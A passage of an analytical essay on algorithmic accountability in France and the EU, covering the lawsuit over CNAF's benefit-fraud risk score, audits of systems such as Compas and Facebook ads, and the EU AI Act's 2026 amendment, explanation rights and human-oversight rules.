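The fund's defence in court is known mainly through its opponents' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), who quotes the fund's arguments in *Mémoire en observations* to rebut them. On Article 22, the fund maintains that calculating a score is not a decision, and that inspectors do not directly see the scores. The claimants answer that inspectors receive the files in order of score and check nearly all of those in the top 1%. If so, it hardly matters whether inspectors can see the scores. The fund's own ethics committee had also warned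 of a "real risk" that the score would count as an automated decision if it largely determined the outcome, according to the committee's minutes (CNAF, 2025).

The claimants must also show that selection for a check affects people significantly, as a loan refusal plainly does. A check that interrupts the money someone needs for rent does so, as in the cases reported by Changer de Cap, one of the claimants, but a check in which an official just reads some payslips may not. Even if the claimants win on this point, the scoring might continue, since a law could authorise it with safeguards.

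The parties also dispute whether the scoring discriminates. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, an internal CNAF study found that single-parent households and households with members from outside the European Union were over-represented among the highest 5% of scores, under both the old model and the new one. The disparity persisted after nationality was removed from the formula. Before the court, the fund questioned whether its own study was reliable or significant, and argued that the remaining criteria are indispensable for calculating entitlements. The claimants reply that an office may need to know that a woman is raising children alone to pay her the right amount, but that this does not entitle it to check her more often.

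This is the claimants' best argument, but it doesn't settle the case, because French law allows an otherwise prohibited criterion if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. The question is therefore whether the fund could find mistakes in some other way. The fund objects that random selection would merely shift the pressure of checks onto other groups. It would, but every household would then face the same risk of a check, whatever its composition. Random checks would also find mistakes, since 18% of the files CNAF drew at random to build the new model contained a large overpayment.

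People can also dispute CNAF's choice to look for overpayments. CNAF justifies this choice with its estimate that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. In 2021, Guillaud wanted CNAF to use its data to help people claim benefits as well. CNAF now says it does, for example in campaigns about the in-work benefit.

By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined the case, including trade unions and European rights groups. The Défenseur des droits had also sent the court an opinion, which La Quadrature du Net said confirmed the discrimination. The association wants the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the EU Court of Justice. It expected a hearing in the spring, but no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

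La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a second action on 12 November, against the rules under which police and benefit offices exchange information. It says that police requests trigger several thousand checks a year and that officers do not have to give a reason. Even if the associations win their action against the score, these checks will continue unless the second action also succeeds.

### Can associations do a regulator's work?

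In 2022 Guillaud took his evidence about CNAF's checks from the report by Changer de Cap, one of the claimants, and in 2026 he praised the book by Régnauld, whose association Le Mouton numérique is another. This shows that he takes their work seriously, but it does not commit him to the claims in the lawsuit or to La Quadrature du Net's wish to ban the score.

Guillaud had already supported such groups more generally in 2017, when he and Marcou called for financial help for associations and independent think tanks that monitor algorithms. They had an interest in this, as Fing was a think tank. They also wanted to protect whistleblowers in every sector of the economy, with an independent agency to receive alerts, an endowment fund, financial reparation and a right to fair legal proceedings. They argued that the public often learns that a system has gone wrong only through a whistleblower,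 an investigation or an independent check. La Quadrature du Net's account of the police exchanges, for example, draws on a former benefits inspector.

One objection to relying on associations is that they have neither the means nor the mandate to contest automated decisions. They are unelected and choose their own cases, so any group of claimants that no association takes up stays unprotected. They also can't compel an office to open its files. More than three years passed between La Quadrature du Net's first request and the release of a current model's code. Public money would help with the means, but an association that depends on state grants may hesitate to sue the state, so the money would have to come through a body that the government can't easily punish.

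The objection is not decisive, because associations can bring cases to regulators without having to replace them. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, brought together more than 170 Uber drivers and complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French data protection authority. Part of the complaint concerned automated decisions to disconnect drivers from the platform. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées : sanction de près de 825 millions d’euros à l’encontre d’UBER* reports that the complaint led the Dutch authority, working with CNIL, to fine the company 824.99 million euros in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers. But the process took six years, and the fine does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately.

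Associations also do some of the mediation that Guillaud and Marcou wanted operators to pay for. The two had imagined outside mediators working alongside an operator's own staff. Changer de Cap and two partner foundations run Espace de droits, a website that helps people appeal, request explanations and obtain their data from benefit offices. Volunteers can help a claimant write to an office, but they cannot make it answer if it has no duty to reply.

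## Audits and the limits of the EU AI Act

Unlike a lawsuit, which begins after somebody has noticed a harm, an audit can test a system before anyone complains. In *Auditer l'IA*, published on 3 December, Guillaud (2026) reviews *Auditing AI*, a short book by eleven authors, including computer scientists, a journalist and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. He writes that audits have become the main way of regulating AI everywhere, and that they risk becoming the only way and growing less effective with use.

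The book defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or norms that concern an AI system. Auditors can often carry one out without seeing the code. To test for discrimination in hiring, for example, they can send an employer two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies. Testing a system without its code partly avoids the conflict with intellectual property that worried Guillaud and Marcou in 2017.

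### Slow audits and small fines

American Airlines launched Sabre, the first automated booking system, in the 1960s, and other airlines sold seats through it. The other airlines demanded an audit after noticing that customers could not book many of their flights. American Airlines had considered it normal to put its own seats first. US regulators eventually ended the practice and required the calculation method to be public.

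The second case began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook kept saying it had solved the problem, but journalists and researchers found new evidence of discrimination each time they audited its advertising system. In 2022 the company settled with the US Justice Department. It paid $115,000, removed the feature responsible and accepted regular independent audits.

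The book concludes from such cases that audits can guarantee fairness and have a major democratic role. Guillaud thinks the same examples could support a quite different conclusion, that audits are difficult and slow and barely punish the companies they catch. He still calls them the least bad option, since nobody has found a better one.

"Guarantee" is indeed too strong for what happened at Facebook, where each audit described a system that the company then changed. But the small fine is weak evidence against audits, because legislators can raise penalties without changing how audits are done. The Justice Department had sued under the Fair Housing Act, which capped the penalty at about that amount. Uber's fine was thousands of times larger because the GDPR ties the maximum to a company's turnover.

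Guillaud's worry that audits will become the only regulatory tool fits the Facebook settlement better. Part of the remedy for failing an audit was more audits, which are useful only if someone can act on the next bad result.

### Fair by what standard?

An audit also needs a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the result. In 2016 ProPublica tested Compas, a program that gives US judges a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. It found that the program tended to rate white defendants as lower risk than black defendants. The company that sold Compas replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

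Two audits of the same program can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A program flags 60 people in the first group as likely to reoffend, and 40 of them do. It flags 15 in the second, and 10 of them do. Two-thirds of the flags are correct in both groups, so the program passes an audit that checks whether its flags are equally reliable. But it has flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40%, compared with 5 of 80, or about 6%, in the second, so it fails an audit that compares those rates.

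Guillaud considers the choice between these standards political. *Auditing AI* opens with the allocation of donated kidneys, a case in which the people affected took part in such a choice. Guillaud had reviewed David Robinson's book on the subject, *Voices in the Code*, in April 2025. Robinson recounts how American experts proposed ranking patients largely by the years of life they would gain from a transplant, which would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients objected at public meetings, and the planners dropped the idea. Under the rule that took effect in 2014, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the patients likely to live longest. Waiting time matters most for the rest, and it counts from the start of dialysis, which helps people who joined the list late.

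In his December review, Guillaud describes this as a continuing dialogue between medicine and patients, in which people monitor the calculation and correct it as knowledge changes. Such a dialogue would be harder to repeat in a benefits office. Doctors and patients both wanted the kidneys to save lives, even though they disagreed about whose lives to save, whereas a fraud department and the families it checks may not agree that the system should exist.

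### What the AI Act covers

Guillaud does not seem to have published a detailed critique of the AI Act, and he gave his two long interviews before the EU adopted it in 2024. But the Act's text can be compared with what he asked for in those interviews.

The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and some forms of social scoring. Guillaud said in 2021 that prohibition was the one approach nobody had tried much, so this is a start, though the list is short. Chatbots and similar systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI. Between these two groups are the high-risk systems, most of which Annex III of the Act lists by use:

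- **Public benefits:** deciding whether people are eligible, or granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming a benefit.
- **Education:** deciding admissions, marking work or watching for cheating in exams.
- **Employment:** sorting job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, or allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour.
- **Credit:** assessing whether a person can repay, except where the system detects financial fraud.

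Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and assess whether it conforms to the Act. This resembles Guillaud's 2022 proposal that technology companies should prove their products harmless, as drug makers must. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which the Act currently provides assessment by outside bodies. Unlike drug makers, who don't approve their own drugs, providers of systems for benefits, admissions, hiring and credit assess their own compliance.

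Some systems in these areas are not subject to the duties. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, so two of Guillaud's examples from 2021, the recalculation of housing aid and the school-placement algorithm, probably fall outside it. A provider can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

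A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The July amendment kept the registration requirement but deleted the provider's summary of its reasons from the entry. Authorities can still request the full assessment. An association reading the database will see which exemption the provider claimed, but not why.

It is unclear whether the Act covers CNAF's risk score. The score profiles households, so the exemption would not apply. But CNAF could argue that the score only selects files for checks and does not reduce or reclaim benefits. It could also argue that the score is not AI, because it uses logistic regression, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI mention among the techniques that can fall outside it. That passage concerns mathematical optimisation, so the argument might fail. If it succeeded,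 an office could avoid the Act by choosing the kind of readable model that Guillaud prefers.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the part of the Act closest to Guillaud's demand for explainable decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the article covers decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

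Article 86 goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because the decision does not have to be solely automated. A rejected job applicant could use it even if a recruiter read her file and weighed the software's ranking against other factors. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc published a contribution arguing that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect. In France, the 2017 decree already entitles people to more information from public administrations, including the algorithm's weights.

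Article 86 also doesn't oblige anyone to change a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, wants to connect it to the Act's complaints procedure. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that a person first ask for the explanation, then complain to the supervisory authority if the explanation suggests a breach. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse. It warns that without clear guidelines, the right could become a formality. That warning seems fair, since "main elements" could mean the three facts that counted most against an applicant or a sentence saying that the recruiter considered her whole profile.

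### Where the law stands in December 2026

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed most of the provisions that matter for decisions about people. The dates in the table come from the amendment and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, and penalties |
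| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, including Article 86 and disclosure by chatbots, except the provisions below |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

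Article 86 has applied since August, but the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also postponed, so a rejected applicant has to guess whether one was used. Guillaud and Marcou wanted this kind of notice in 2017.

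The high-risk rules will apply to systems in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union specifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. An employer could therefore buy an old hiring program in 2029 and have no obligations to applicants under these rules. Public authorities can't rely on this exemption indefinitely. If the Act covers CNAF's current model, which dates from January 2026, the fund may have until August 2030 to comply.

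The amendment was one of two proposals in the Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The second, which covers data and would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. As proposed, it would let a company fully automate a decision that it needs for a contract, even if a human could make that decision. A lender could then refuse a loan automatically without having to show why no employee could review the application. The customer could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The proposal would also let a company reject a request for personal data as abusive if it considers that the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. An employer might well use this ground to refuse a worker who requests her data to prepare a case against it.

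### Critics and defenders

La Quadrature du Net, which is suing over CNAF's score, has its own criticisms, separate from Guillaud's. When the EU adopted the Act in May 2024, the association announced in the title of an article that the techno-solutionist rush could continue. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, its representative later told a parliamentary inquiry that the Digital Omnibus was particularly worrying. The association believes that the GDPR represented an alternative model, which the omnibus weakens, and that Europe should enforce its existing rules more strongly. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations likewise object that legislators cut back safeguards that had not yet begun to apply.

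The Act's defenders don't claim that it is perfect. Barichella (2025), writing for the Jacques Delors Institute, sees it as a genuine attempt by public authorities and democratic processes to regain control of a sector that some people fear will soon be uncontrollable. In JSS's *AI Act* (2026), the lawyer Alexandra Jouclard defends the postponement as more than a gift to companies, because supervisors also need time to acquire the tools to inspect complex systems. In August, France still needed a law to divide the work between four authorities. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

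The defenders have a good case for postponing the technical requirements, because the European standards for how companies should test accuracy or data quality were late, and an inspector can't check much without them. The case for delaying the notice is much weaker, because an office that uses a score knows that it does and could say so in its letters immediately.

### Does the human correct the machine?

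Human oversight is among the duties postponed to December 2027. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand the output, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop the system. This depends on the person noticing when the system is wrong.

In a 2022 article on human oversight of government algorithms, the data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable, since there is always an official to blame. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who used a risk score to predict defendants' behaviour were less accurate than the score alone, and could not judge well how accurate the score was. The participants were online volunteers, not judges, so experienced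 officials might do better, though that would need evidence.

In October, Guillaud (2026) reviewed Green's new book, *Algorithmic Realism*, in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*. He describes Green's proposal to replace the "human in the loop" with an "algorithm in the loop", which means starting from the decision people have to make and asking what a calculation could add. Guillaud also recounts a project in Boston, where Green was supposed to help ambulances arrive faster. Green found that many calls came from people who needed social services, and the city created a dedicated team for them, which freed ambulances for emergencies. An official who only approved or rejected a program's ambulance routes would never have found this solution.

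Guillaud himself adds that calculations are faulty more often than not. He gives no figure, but an office could measure how well its staff catch errors by adding files with known errors to an official's pile and counting how many she corrects. If she approves nearly all of them, she is not providing oversight. Karrie Karahalios, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, studied a university system that gave automated feedback and found that students had to learn to be wary of its corrections.

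Since 2017, Guillaud has wanted people to have a human to talk to. The mediator he and Marcou had in mind does a different job from the overseer in Article 14, so Green's findings don't necessarily count against him. An overseer sees the program's output and perhaps the data behind it, and both may look normal even if the office has recorded a claimant's wages twice. The claimant knows what she earned and can tell a mediator, but neither Article 14 nor Article 86 requires anyone to listen to her.
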